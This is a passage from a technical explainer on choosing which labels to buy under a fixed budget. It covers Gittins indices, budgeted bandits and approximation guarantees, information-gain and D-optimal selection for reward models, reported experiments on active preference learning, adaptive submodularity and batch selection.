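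The definition extends to options that reveal their quality gradually. Suppose the only alternative to sampling an option is to take a sure payoff and stop for good. The option's index is the payoff that makes stopping now as good as continuing, when the buyer can still stop later. Scully and Terenin work this out for boxes with two stages of inspection, such as a cheap look followed by an expensive opening. For a coin with a Beta posterior, the index requires numerical approximation.

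The index policy is optimal under fairly strict conditions. The options must be independent, and each must stay unchanged while the buyer samples another (if it changes, the problem is a restless bandit). In addition, either rewards must be discounted by a constant factor per step, or the process must be sure to end, as when the buyer pays for each sample and finally takes a prize.

### What a hard budget changes

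The optimality theorem doesn't cover the company's case, in which it has 300 labels and makes one choice at the end. In Pandora's box, opening box 1 costs 1 whatever the other boxes contain. Under a fixed budget, using a label on A means giving up what the company could have learned by using it on B or C. How much it gives up depends on the state of all three assistants and on how many labels remain.

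Guha and Munagala (2013), in *Approximation Algorithms for Bayesian Multi-Armed Bandit Problems*, trace the difficulty to the loss of an exchange property. In the ordinary bandit problem, a pull yields a reward that depends only on the arm's own state, regardless of when the pull happens. A planner can therefore analyze each arm separately and then order the pulls. When only the final choice yields a reward, a label's value depends on the other arms' states at the end.

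Madani and colleagues use three coins to show that no score based on each option's record alone can always identify the best option to label next. Suppose one label is left, assistant A is at Beta(1,1) and assistant B is at Beta(5,3). The label should go to A, because an acceptable answer would raise A's mean to 0.667, above B's 0.625, while no single label on B could change the pick. If assistant C is also available at Beta(17,9), with a mean of 0.654, the label should go to B instead. An acceptable answer would raise either A or B to 0.667, above C, but B is more likely to give one. Adding C doesn't change A's or B's record, so scores based only on those records would rank A and B in the same order as before.

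A price per label wouldn't fully solve this problem. In Pandora's problem, the player must open a box before taking its prize, but the company can pick an assistant after any number of labels, including none. Scully and Terenin call this optional inspection and discuss it among the problems that the index does not solve exactly.

Independence is also a doubtful assumption for AI outputs. If a doctor finds a wrong dose in one answer about children's medicines, similar answers become more suspect, so one label should change the posterior for many items. The three assistants may share training data and therefore weaknesses. Giving all three the same questions, as a careful team would do to compare them, also violates the assumption. *Budgeted Bayesian Bandits for Future Utilization* (Guha, 2026) explicitly excludes evaluations that score several models on the same test examples.

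### How close can a fast method get?

Madani and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard when labels have different costs. Their proof uses the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of objects that fits in a bag of limited capacity. Suppose each candidate is either perfect or useless, and one test reveals which. A buyer who wants the best chance of finding a perfect candidate must choose the most promising set of tests that fits the budget. A fast method for every labeling problem would therefore also solve every knapsack problem quickly.

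The proof doesn't work when all labels cost the same. Madani and colleagues left that case open, and Guha reports no exact method for it that avoids the explosion in the number of states.

Researchers have therefore looked for fast methods that guarantee a share of the best possible result. Guha and Munagala relax the problem so that the budget has to hold only on average over all possible outcomes, instead of in every run. With a suitable penalty for each label, the computer can then plan each arm separately, as in Pandora's box. A final step combines the separate plans into one policy that stays within the real budget. For the problem of one final choice, according to Guha, this guarantees at least 1/3 of the best policy's expected quality.

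Goel, Khanna and Null (2008), in *The Ratio Index for Budgeted Learning, with Applications*, sought the same kind of guarantee by scoring each arm. An arm's ratio index is the highest expected payoff per unit of resources that any plan for that arm alone can achieve. A plan's resource use is the share of the label budget it is expected to use plus the probability that it finally chooses the arm. Goel and colleagues claimed that sampling the arm with the highest ratio index achieves at least 0.22 of the best value. They also claimed that the Gittins index with a discount factor of 1 − 1/h, where h is the number of labels, achieves a constant but much smaller fraction of the best value.

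However, Guha notes that a preprint, apparently this one, was withdrawn in 2016 after its authors reported a bug. Both guarantees are therefore uncertain. The paper's theorem that no exact index exists is better supported, since the three-coin example establishes the same point.

Guha's own preprint, from October 2026, shows that the earlier algorithm can guarantee no more than 1/3 of the best value. On some problems it picks the first arm without testing any, although testing them all would yield three times as much. His replacement ranks the arms by expected payoff per unit of resources and follows each arm's plan until the plan selects or rejects the arm. If the budget runs out partway through a plan, the buyer takes the arm under test. This guarantees about 0.43 of the best value for any set of independent arms whose expected payoff does not rise merely through further testing, a condition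 that posterior means meet.

A second algorithm's guarantee approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, when the budget multiplied by the relaxed problem's value is much larger than the logarithm of the ratio of the number of arms to that value. If the company's relaxed value is 0.7, it seems to meet this condition, since 300 × 0.7 = 210 is far above ln(3/0.7) ≈ 1.5. With 300 labels, however, the company can rely only on the 0.43 guarantee, because the second guarantee improves slowly. The second algorithm caps the number of labels for each arm, and with an error setting of 5%, Guha's formula puts the cap at about 20,000 labels per assistant.

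Even a guarantee of 0.63 would be of little use to this company, because with flat priors, picking one of the three assistants blindly already achieves two thirds of the most that any policy could. These guarantees are more useful when most candidates are nearly worthless and good ones are rare. Goel and colleagues give the example of an advertiser with 100,000 possible search phrases and money for 100 clicks.

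For searches like that, simple regret can be misleading too. Guha uses a needle-in-a-haystack problem in which each of n candidates is perfect with probability 1/n and otherwise worthless, and one label reveals whether a candidate is perfect. With 200 candidates and 100 labels, the best policy ends up with a perfect candidate 40% of the time. Perfect information would raise this to 63%. The difference, a regret of 0.24 before rounding, is due entirely to the limited budget, so no other policy could reduce it.

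With 10,000 candidates and the same 100 labels, the best policy succeeds about 1% of the time, while a policy that inspects one candidate and then guesses succeeds 0.02% of the time. Their regrets are almost the same, 0.622 and 0.632, even though the best policy succeeds fifty times as often. Guha therefore splits regret into the part that no policy could avoid with the given budget and the part due to the chosen policy, and he also bases his test for when to stop on this split. If the unavoidable part is large, a better policy won't help much, and the company needs more labels or fewer candidates.

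### Simple rules that work well

Madani and colleagues also computed optimal strategies for small problems in which all coins had the same prior and cost. These strategies usually kept flipping a coin while it came up heads and moved to the next after a tail. Their Biased-Robin rule follows this pattern. It labels one arm until that arm fails, then moves to the next, and returns to the first after the last. With two arms, it is the policy Robbins analyzed in 1952.

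If the three assistants' true rates are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, a visit lasts 10, 5 and 2 labels on average. In the long run, about 59% of the labels go to the best assistant, 29% to the second and 12% to the worst. The rule needs no prior and no calculation, and labeling can stop at any time. It works less well when the assistants are very reliable. At 99% acceptable answers, a visit lasts 100 labels on average, so 300 labels may cover only one round.

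In simulations with ten coins and up to ten flips, Biased-Robin came very close to the optimum. It also did well with larger budgets, and its advantage over most other rules was greater when there were more coins and when most coins had high rates of heads. One-step lookahead performed poorly, again because of ties. With flat priors, no single flip has any value once any coin has come up heads.

A version of the Gittins index adapted to the remaining budget did reasonably well but explored too little. With 30 coins and 70 flips, it collected 59 heads on average, compared with 54 for Biased-Robin, so its cumulative regret was lower. But Biased-Robin chose better coins at the end, which gave it lower simple regret. The evidence for Biased-Robin comes from experiments with identical costs and priors, and it is still unknown whether the rule's regret always stays within a constant multiple of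 the optimum.

Lizotte and colleagues tested a similar rule, Biased-Robin, for training a classifier. In their problem, the buyer knows each example's class and pays for its features, such as the results of medical tests. Biased-Robin keeps buying the same feature as long as the classifier's estimated loss falls. On simulated data with ten features, all informative to some degree, it did no better than buying the features in rotation. When only one feature was informative, it needed about half as many purchases as rotation to reach the same error.

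They also tried a lookahead rule that calculates the expected result of spending the rest of the budget on each feature, buys a single value of the best one, and then recalculates. This rule, the only one that took the remaining budget into account, did best on a data set of 8,124 edible and poisonous mushrooms with a budget of 100 purchases. In a longer run, looking 30 purchases ahead worked better early on, and looking 80 ahead worked better later.

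The Gittins index has also proved useful where its optimality theorem doesn't apply. Bayesian optimization searches for the best setting of a system that is expensive to test, using a statistical model to predict the results of untested settings. Neighboring settings tend to give similar results, so the options aren't independent. *Cost-aware Bayesian Optimization via the Pandora's Box Gittins Index* (2024) still treats each setting as a box, using the model's current prediction as the odds of what's inside and the cost of the test as the price of opening it. Two variants performed promisingly, whether or not the tests differed in cost. The gains tended to be largest on problems with many dimensions or several peaks.

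## Which questions teach a reward model the most?

The planning methods above treat the three assistants as separate arms, so a label on one doesn't affect the others. But in a reward model, one doctor's verdict on one pair of answers shifts the scores of many other answers. A buyer could in principle compute the EVSI of each candidate pair, much as Kapoor and colleagues did for voicemail messages. With 22,500 candidate pairs and two possible verdicts on each, however, choosing a single label would take 45,000 retrainings. The buyer would also have to assign a payoff to every future use of the reward model.

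*Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) gives both difficulties, the amount of computation required and the unknown payoff, as reasons to choose queries by how much information they provide instead. In this approach, called Bayesian experimental design, the buyer picks the query whose answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters the most.

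### Expected information gain

The usual measure of uncertainty is Shannon entropy, H. For a yes-or-no answer with probability p of "yes", it is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 bit at p = 0.5, 0.47 bits at p = 0.9, and 0 when the answer is certain. Now let θ stand for all the parameters of the reward model, D for the labels so far, x for a candidate query and y for its answer. Lindley's expected information gain is

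EIG(x) = H[θ | D] − E_y( H[θ | D, x, y] )

or the uncertainty about the parameters now, minus the uncertainty expected after the answer. *Bayesian Active Learning for Censored Regression* (2024) notes that this equals the mutual information between θ and y. Mutual information is symmetric, so the buyer can equally ask how much knowing the parameters would reduce uncertainty about the answer. Houlsby and colleagues used this to rewrite the formula:

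EIG(x) = H[y | x, D] − E_θ( H[y | x, θ] )

The first term is the entropy of the prediction after averaging over all plausible parameter settings. The second is the average entropy of the predictions from the individual settings. The rule is called Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD). It's much easier to compute, because the entropy of a yes-or-no answer takes one line of arithmetic and the same posterior can be used for every candidate query.

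Suppose two reward models are equally likely to be right. For each of three pairs, they give these probabilities that a doctor would prefer answer A to answer B:

| What differs between A and B | Model 1 | Model 2 | Averaged prediction | Its entropy | Average entropy of the two models | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dose | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 bits |
| Only the wording | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
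| The length | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.15 bits |

Lindley's original formula gives the same result for the dose pair. If the doctor prefers A, the probability of Model 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.47 bits. For the wording pair, each choice has a probability of 0.5 under both models, so the label cannot change the probability of either model.

The averaged prediction is 0.5 for both the dose pair and the wording pair, but only the dose pair's uncertainty comes from ignorance, which a label can reduce. The wording pair's uncertainty is noise and would remain after a thousand labels. A rule that picks the pair nearest to 50–50 ranks these two pairs equally, and it ranks the wording pair above the length pair. Houlsby and colleagues cite demonstrations in which such rules keep querying the noisiest examples.

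*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) includes an example in which a real language model was asked whether a comment was positive or negative. Two of its answers were "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The paper's method rated this pair as least informative and picked a pair in which one answer was "positive" and the other "Neutral".

However, BALD cannot find a mistake that all the plausible models share, because it selects questions on which they differ. If both models give A a probability of 0.99, the gain is zero, even if every doctor would choose B.

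### Bradley-Terry and D-optimal design

To learn scores from comparisons, developers need a rule that connects the two. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, in which the probability of preferring A to B depends on the difference between their scores r:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88.

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, start with the simplest case, where the score is a weighted sum of an answer's features. Let dᵢ be the list of feature differences between the two answers in pair i, and pᵢ the predicted probability that the first one wins. The Fisher information matrix for the weights is

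I = Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) dᵢdᵢᵀ

The factor pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is the variance of the verdict, which is highest when both verdicts are equally likely. The matrix dᵢdᵢᵀ shows which features differ and by how much. With enough labels, the inverse of I approximates the posterior covariance of the weights.

D-optimal design picks the pairs that maximize the determinant of this matrix. A larger determinant means that the region of plausible weights has a smaller volume. The entropy of a normal distribution depends on the logarithm of the determinant of its covariance, so if the matrix includes the earlier labels, D-optimal design is approximately the same rule as maximizing expected information gain.

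For example, suppose answers have only two features, accuracy and warmth, each with an estimated weight of 1. Earlier labels have produced a matrix with 10 for accuracy, 1 for warmth and zeros elsewhere, so its determinant is 10.

| Difference within the candidate pair | Predicted probability | Added to the matrix | New determinant | Reduction in the plausible region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in accuracy | 0.73 | 0.20 for accuracy | 10.2 | 1% |
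| 1 in warmth | 0.73 | 0.20 for warmth | 12.0 | 9% |
| 2 in warmth | 0.88 | 0.42 for warmth | 14.2 | 16% |
| 4 in warmth | 0.98 | 0.28 for warmth | 12.8 | 12% |

The rule favors warmth because the earlier labels contain little information about it, regardless of whether warmth matters to patients. A wider gap makes a label more informative, up to the point where the verdict is almost certain in advance.

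### Estimating uncertainty in a large model

These formulas need a posterior, which nobody can compute exactly for a large neural network. Even a normal approximation for nine billion parameters would need a covariance matrix with about 8 × 10^19 entries. Researchers therefore use several approximations.

An ensemble is a set of models trained from different random starting points, which the buyer treats as samples from the posterior. BALD is then the entropy of their average prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. Training many full copies takes a lot of compute, so Asghari and colleagues share one language model among 100 pairs of small networks, or heads, which together add well under 5% to the parameters. They score a pair of responses by the variance of the predicted preference across heads. For the two models in the earlier table, the variance is 0.16 for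 the dose, 0.04 for the length and 0 for the wording, which is the same ranking BALD gives. Melikidze and colleagues also use an ensemble of small networks, and credit 2024 work by Dwaracherla and colleagues and by Melo and colleagues.

Dropout takes less compute. The developer runs a single network many times, switching off a different random part of it each time, and measures how much the predictions vary. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) cites evidence that dropout approximates the posterior poorly.

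Last-layer methods treat everything below the network's final layer as a fixed set of features and apply the formulas above to the final weights alone. With 1,024 features, the matrix has about a million entries, which is manageable. Shen and colleagues use this approach and caution that it depends on informative features. If a safe dose and a dangerous one have the same features, no choice of final weights can separate them, yet the calculated uncertainty can still be low.

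Zhou and Biyik instead confine the parameters to a small subspace, derived from an initial training run, and update a normal posterior over that subspace after each answer. In simulated control tasks, their method used labels at least as efficiently as four other approximations and ran much faster. They did not test it on language models. *ActiveDPO* (2025) calculates uncertainty from the gradients of the language model being trained, compressed by random projection, so it needs no separate reward model.

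### What the experiments found

According to Asghari and colleagues, a 2024 study by Dwaracherla and colleagues found that choosing pairs by uncertainty could significantly improve a reward model while the language model stayed fixed. Asghari and colleagues put the savings in the 2024 studies at two- to fivefold, on a narrower range of prompts than they used themselves.

Shen and colleagues compared eight selection rules, using three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and prompts from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless datasets. Open-source reward models supplied the labels in place of annotators. In each round, they drew 500 prompts, formed 22,500 pairs of answers, and used each rule to pick between 125 and 1,000 of them. Reward models trained on pairs picked by two versions of D-optimal design ranked unseen answers best for a given number of labels, and their results varied less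 between runs. The rules they beat included picking the pairs with predicted preferences nearest to 50–50, picking the pairs with the largest predicted gaps between answers, and *BatchBALD* (2019), an extension of BALD that avoids picking pairs that provide the same information in one batch. D-optimal design also did better with small batches and frequent retraining.

Selection also helped with process reward models, which score each step of a solution. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) trained one model on 256,000 selected items and another on 256,000 random ones from a pool of over a million. The model trained on selected items did consistently better on ProcessBench, a test of spotting errors in reasoning.

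The largest claimed saving comes from Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind. For each prompt, their algorithm generated sixteen answers and requested a label for the pair with the highest variance across heads. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched conventional training on 200,000. However, the conventional method collected all its labels on answers from the starting model, while the new one updated both the reward model and the language model after every 64 labels. A version that updated just as often but chose pairs at random also did much better than the conventional method, so the tenfold figure overstates the saving from selection alone. Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold saving at a million labels, by extrapolating from fitted curves.

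Melikidze and colleagues ran a more direct test. They generated answers with 30 open-weight models, used a language model as the judge, and changed only the rule for choosing pairs. The table shows the improvement over the same starting model, measured by the average of four benchmarks for the fine-tuned language model and by the RewardBench 2 score for the reward model.

| How the rule chooses pairs | Fine-tuned language model | Reward model |
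|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Highest uncertainty (InfoMax) | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Two likely best answers (DTS) | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| One likely best, one likely worst (DRTS) | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| Largest plausible gap (DeltaUCB) | +0.120 | +0.339 |

They treat differences below 0.008 for the language model and 0.02 for the reward model as noise. By that standard, InfoMax, the rule closest to expected information gain, does not clearly improve on random choice for the reward model, and it is worse for fine-tuning. DTS, which comes from bandit theory, finds good answers as intended, but comparing two good answers provides a weak training signal.

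The gap-based rules saved labels. Language models fine-tuned on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs selected by these rules beat models trained on 60,000 random pairs. The saving was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match training on the full dataset without active selection.

DeltaUCB succeeded even though Shen and colleagues found that picking the largest predicted gap did worse than D-optimal design. One possible reason is that DeltaUCB picks the largest gap that is still plausible, so uncertainty makes a pair more likely to be chosen. A pool of answers from 30 models of very different sizes probably also contains more useful contrasts than a pool from one model.

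*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found almost no benefit from active selection over random selection. The study used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and collected new pairs from the model as it learned. It tested four models with up to 7 billion parameters and several automated judges. Active selection did not meaningfully increase how often the trained model beat its starting version, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long. It helped one fragile model, Gemma-2B. On the harmlessness task with one judge, random selection reduced that model's general benchmark scores by 9.55 points on average, with wide variation between runs, while active selection left them unchanged.

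This is weaker evidence against information gain than it looks. Oh and colleagues tested one active method, which first picks the prompts where the model's answers vary most, and then the pairs with the largest predicted gap. A model can give varied answers to a prompt because many answers are good. Neither step measures disagreement among plausible reward models, so the method doesn't separate ignorance from noise. Their explanation is that answers from a well-pretrained model are already informative enough for a random sample to work.

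Nearly all of these experiments used automated judges. The simulated annotator in Asghari and colleagues' study followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and the same simulator graded the results. A group of doctors may not be so consistent. The experiments also had budgets of thousands of labels, so they are weak evidence of how much selection can help a company with a budget of 300.

### Information about what?

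A deeper objection is that knowing more about the parameters may not improve the decision. In the knowledge-gradient example with three crowd-labeled items, another label for the item with one positive and one negative label has an expected information gain of 0.16 bits and may settle the verdict. For the item with a single positive label, the expected gain is higher, at 0.20 bits, but no single further label can improve the verdict. A buyer who maximizes information gain therefore picks a label whose EVSI is zero. Information gain does avoid the knowledge gradient's problem, because it stays positive as long as the true share of positive votes is uncertain.

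*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* applies the objection to D-optimal design and to the related G-optimal design, which minimizes the largest prediction variance across pairs. Both depend on how wide the confidence interval for a score difference is, but not on where it lies. Suppose the interval for one pair runs from 0.5 to 3.5, and for another from −0.2 to 0.6. The first interval is wider, but it is entirely above zero, so the better answer is already clear. The label should go to the second pair, whose interval includes zero. The paper proposes picking the pair whose interval would have to shrink most to exclude zero.

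The difference can be large. Suppose there are 100 independent features, each with its own pair, and the score difference is 1 for 99 of the pairs and 0.1 for the last pair. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a G-optimal rule needs about 100/0.1² = 10,000 labels to get every preference right, because it spreads the labels almost evenly across the pairs. The new rule needs about 100 + 1/0.1² = 200 labels.

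On Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, the new rule predicted held-out preferences more accurately than random choice and four other methods, averaged over 50 runs. D-optimal design did well early and then stalled, while picking the pairs nearest to 50–50 started slowly and caught up. When the reward models chose the best of eight answers, the new rule's advantage over D-optimal design was smaller, and some confidence intervals included zero.

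This rule picks near-ties, whereas Melikidze and colleagues succeeded with wide gaps. The two results are compatible because ordering every pair correctly is a different goal from training a language model.

BALD takes no account of which inputs the model will face, so it can favor data of little relevance. In *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023) propose the expected predictive information gain (EPIG). It also uses mutual information, but between the candidate's label and the label of a target example, averaged over the examples that matter to the buyer. *When, Where, How* (2026), which adapts EPIG to models for tabular data, points out that the score for a target is zero exactly when no possible label for the candidate would change the prediction for that target.

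Suppose the company is unsure how doctors rank two doses and, independently, how readers rank two styles of poem. In each case, it has two equally likely hypotheses: one gives the first option a 0.9 probability of being preferred, and the other gives it 0.1. BALD gives a dose pair and a poem pair the same score, 0.53 bits. But if the assistant will answer only medical questions, and the target is another dose pair to which the same hypotheses apply, EPIG gives the dose pair 0.32 bits and the poem pair 0.

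Bickford Smith and colleagues report better predictions with EPIG than with BALD across a range of datasets and models. *Unifying Approaches in Active Learning and Active Sampling via Fisher Information* (2022) shows how to approximate predictive information with Fisher information matrices, so it should be usable with last-layer methods too.

EPIG requires the buyer to say in advance which examples matter. Houlsby and colleagues defend measuring information about the parameters because the buyer may not know, and they report that BALD compared well with decision-based methods that had more information and needed far more computation. A medical company knows roughly what its patients ask, but if it uses ordinary patient questions as the target, a question about overdoses that comes up once in 10,000 conversations will have almost no weight in the average. EPIG also counts a bit of uncertainty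 about a lethal dose the same as a bit about a greeting, so the company would have to give the overdose questions extra weight itself.

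## How good is choosing greedily, and how should a batch be chosen?

Most of the rules so far score every available label, buy the one with the highest score, and repeat. This method, called greedy selection, involves no planning ahead, and the two-review example showed that it can miss a good purchase. But for objectives that meet certain conditions, mainly diminishing returns, greedy selection can't fall far short of the best possible choice.

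### Diminishing returns

Let f(A) be the value of labeling a set of items A. The function f is submodular if, whenever B contains all of A and the item e is not in B,

f(A ∪ {e}) − f(A) ≥ f(B ∪ {e}) − f(B)

so an item adds at least as much to a small set as to a larger one that contains it. The function is monotone if adding an item never lowers the value.

Suppose the company can afford to review two answers and wants them to cover as many of six medical topics as possible. Answer X covers topics 1 to 4, Y covers 1, 2 and 5, and Z covers 3, 4 and 6. Greedy selection takes X first, then Y or Z, and covers five topics, while Y and Z together would cover all six.

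Nemhauser and colleagues proved in 1978 that if f is monotone and submodular, and the empty set is worth zero, k greedy choices achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the value of the best set of k items. Golovin and Krause (2010) recount this result in *Adaptive Submodularity*.

To see why, let V be the value of the best set of k items and f(A) the value of the set A chosen so far. Adding all k items of the best set to A would raise the value to at least V. Because of diminishing returns, the gains from adding each of those items to A on its own sum to at least V − f(A), so at least one item would close 1/k of that gap or more. The greedy choice gains at least as much, so each step leaves at most 1 − 1/k of the previous gap. After k steps, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k times V, which is less than V/e.

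Feige showed in 1998 that no fast method can guarantee more than 63% of the best possible value for every such problem, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. In a particular case, the buyer can often show that the greedy choice did better than that, because the best set of k answers can't beat the current set by more than the sum of the k largest gains still available. For example, X and Y cover five topics. Answer Z would add one more and no other answer would add any, so no pair can cover more than six.

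### Choices that depend on earlier answers

When the buyer sees each label before choosing the next, greedy choice should be compared with the best policy rather than the best fixed set. Let ψ be the labels seen so far and Δ(e | ψ) the expected gain in f from labeling e next. Golovin and Krause call f adaptive monotone if Δ is never negative. They call it adaptive submodular if, for every possible run of answers, Δ(e | ψ) ≥ Δ(e | ψ′) whenever ψ′ contains all the labels in ψ.

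They proved that, under both conditions, greedy selection achieves at least 63% of the expected value of the best policy with the same number of labels, even if that policy plans ahead. With twice as many labels as the best policy, greedy selection achieves at least 86%. These figures assume a correct prior. If a wrong prior leads the buyer to choose items with only half the highest true gain, the 63% guarantee falls to 39%.

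Clustered failures violate the condition. In a case adapted from Golovin and Krause, an assistant's answers about children's doses are either all wrong or all right, with equal probability, and the company wants to find as many wrong answers as it can. The first review is expected to find half a wrong answer. If it finds one, every further review is certain to find another, so the expected gain per review doubles from one half to one.

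A buyer may instead want to reach a target value Q at the lowest expected cost. Golovin and Krause first claimed that greedy selection costs at most ln(Q/η) + 1 times the minimum, where η is the smallest amount by which a policy can miss the target. Nan and Saligrama described a flaw in the proof in *Comments on the proof of adaptive submodular function minimization* (2017), and Golovin and Krause weakened the bound to the square of that factor.

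Harris and Nagarajan (2024), in *Lower Bound on the Greedy Approximation Ratio for Adaptive Submodular Cover*, disproved that version too. Their counterexample has four tests, and the buyer needs one success. Tests a and b depend on separate pairs of hidden coins, while test c depends on one coin from each pair. The fourth test always succeeds but costs more. Tests a, b and c look equally good at first, so a greedy buyer may start with c. That order costs 15% more than the best one, which skips c. Both earlier formulas give a factor of exactly 1 here, which would wrongly imply that greedy selection is optimal.

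*Minimum Cost Adaptive Submodular Cover* (Al-Thani, Cui and Nagarajan, 2022) proves the guarantee that still holds, a factor of 4(1 + ln(Q/η)) for a slightly narrower class of problems. Nobody can improve this by more than a constant factor unless P = NP.

### Restoring the guarantee for noisy labels

Whether the conditions hold depends on how the buyer measures progress. Suppose labels are never wrong and exactly one of several hypotheses is true. Each label eliminates the hypotheses that don't fit it, and those that remain form the version space. Golovin and Krause showed that the total probability of the eliminated hypotheses is adaptive submodular. With yes-or-no labels of equal price, the greedy choice is the question that splits the remaining probability most evenly, which also has the highest information gain.

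This agreement no longer holds when answers are noisy, and information gain is not adaptive submodular in general. In the release decision with a 0.02 prior probability of a flaw, the first review has an expected information gain of 0.038 bits. If it raises a flag, the company becomes less certain, and the expected gain from a second review rises to 0.214 bits. Averaged over both results of the first review, the expected gain from the second is only 0.032 bits, so returns diminish on average but not after every answer.

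*Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010) restored a guarantee by treating noise as extra hypotheses. If exactly one of N labels is wrong and nobody knows which, each hypothesis becomes N noiseless copies, one for each possible error. The buyer only needs to find the group of copies that contains the truth. If even the full set of labels would leave doubt, each group instead contains all the patterns of answers that lead to the same decision.

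The equivalence class edge cutting algorithm (EC²) draws an edge between every two hypotheses in different groups and weights it by the product of their probabilities. A label cuts an edge if it rules out the hypothesis at either end. EC² buys the label with the highest expected weight cut per unit of cost and stops when no edges are left.

For example, suppose a model has exactly one of 100 equally likely faults. Each test detects one fault, and only fault 100 would block the release. Every test rules out the same probability on average, so a rule that only shrinks the version space may run about 50 tests before it finds the fault. EC² uses 99 edges, each joining fault 100 to one of the others. Test 100 cuts all of them whatever its result, while any other test cuts 1.98 on average, so EC² runs test 100 and stops.

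Golovin and colleagues claimed that EC² costs at most 2 ln(1/p) + 1 times the minimum, where p is the probability of the least likely hypothesis or copy. That claim relies on the flawed theorem. Al-Thani and colleagues' result gives a factor of 4(1 + 2 ln(1/p)) instead. Both factors can be useless when there is a lot of noise. With twenty yes-or-no labels, each independently wrong 10% of the time, every hypothesis has about a million copies, and the least likely error pattern has probability 10^−20. The corrected factor is then above 370, although there are only twenty labels to buy. A modified prior gives a better factor when all labels cost the same, but that factor still grows with the number of labels.

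EC² also guarantees only the decision that the full set of labels would support. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) notes that when tests are noisy, some chance of error can remain even after every test.

Golovin and colleagues proposed a faster approximation that avoids listing all the copies. They tested it on 1,000 simulated people whose noisy choices between lotteries followed one of four economic theories. It identified the right theory more often than information gain, which did better than random questions. Version-space reduction and one-step value of information both did worse than random questions. When the theories' parameters were also uncertain, information gain did slightly better than the approximation, so the evidence for preferring the approximation is mixed.

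### Choosing a batch

All these policies wait for each answer before choosing the next item. Most buyers can't work this way, because several doctors label at once and retraining a model after every label takes too long, so they send items out in batches.

The simplest method scores each item separately and picks the items with the highest scores. Suppose items A and B are near-duplicates that would provide 0.9 bits each but only 0.95 bits together. Item C would provide 0.6 bits alone and 1.4 bits together with either of them. The simplest method picks A and B, which provide about a third less information than the best pair. If we instead pick A and then rescore the remaining items by how much they would add to it, B scores 0.05 bits and C scores 0.5, so we pick C.

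*BatchBALD*, from 2019, applies this reasoning to BALD. It scores a batch by how much information all its labels together would give about the model's parameters, so it counts any overlap only once. If the labels are independent once the parameters are known, this score is submodular, and a batch built greedily scores at least 63% as high as the best batch.

The first test of BatchBALD used handwritten digits, with every image appearing three times with slight noise. In batches of ten, choosing the images with the highest BALD scores did worse than choosing at random, while BatchBALD still did well. On the ordinary digits, without the repeated images, BatchBALD needed a median of 200 labels to reach 95% accuracy, and BALD needed 250.

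The joint score is hard to compute because it requires a sum over every combination of labels, and ten images with ten possible digits each have 10^10 combinations. BatchBALD calculates the score exactly for about the first four items and then estimates it by sampling. *Scalable Batch Acquisition for Deep Bayesian Active Learning* (Rubashevskii, Kotova and Panov, 2023) develops an approximation for large batches that takes less computation.

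Hu and Mussmann (2025), in *Myopic Bayesian Decision Theory for Batch Active Learning*, start from the decision instead. They choose the item whose label would most reduce the expected prediction error on the examples that matter if it were the last label bought. Under logarithmic loss, this is the item with the highest EPIG score. EPIG is therefore a form of the knowledge gradient, with better predictions as the payoff.

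Their method, partial batch label sampling (ParBaLS), fills a batch by making up temporary labels. It picks the first item by EPIG and draws ten plausible labels for it from the current posterior. It updates ten copies of the model, each with one of these labels, and picks the next item by its average score across the copies. This continues until the batch is full. The method then discards the made-up labels and sends the items to the annotators. In the example above, once each copy has a label for A, item B adds little. The computation grows in proportion to the batch size, not exponentially.

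Hu and Mussmann tested ParBaLS on twelve classification tasks with tables, text and images, training a simple Bayesian classifier on features from existing networks. In one setting, they began with labels for 100 randomly chosen items and added batches of 20 until they had roughly 300. The table shows the final accuracy, in percent, on five of the tasks. In the "shifted" tasks, the test covers only two of the three classes in the pool, so many items in the pool are irrelevant.

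| Task | Random | Highest BALD scores | Highest EPIG scores | ParBaLS | Least confident predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline satisfaction | 87.2 | 86.9 | 88.8 | 89.4 | 89.2 |
| News topics, shifted | 75.8 | 72.6 | 84.4 | 86.2 | 80.3 |
| Everyday images, shifted | 76.1 | 73.0 | 93.7 | 95.3 | 82.8 |
| Wildlife photos, one class against the rest | 83.5 | 75.0 | 82.3 | 86.0 | 91.0 |
| Satellite images, one class against the rest | 90.6 | 89.8 | 96.0 | 98.0 | 99.3 |

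Choosing the examples with the highest BALD scores gave lower average accuracy than choosing at random on nine of the twelve tasks. Most of the improvement over BALD came from switching to EPIG, and choosing the batch jointly added at most a few points on these five tasks. In a second setting, with 500 starting labels and batches of 10, ParBaLS and plain EPIG differed by no more than one point on ten of the twelve tasks. Joint selection seems to matter most when labels are few and batches are large.

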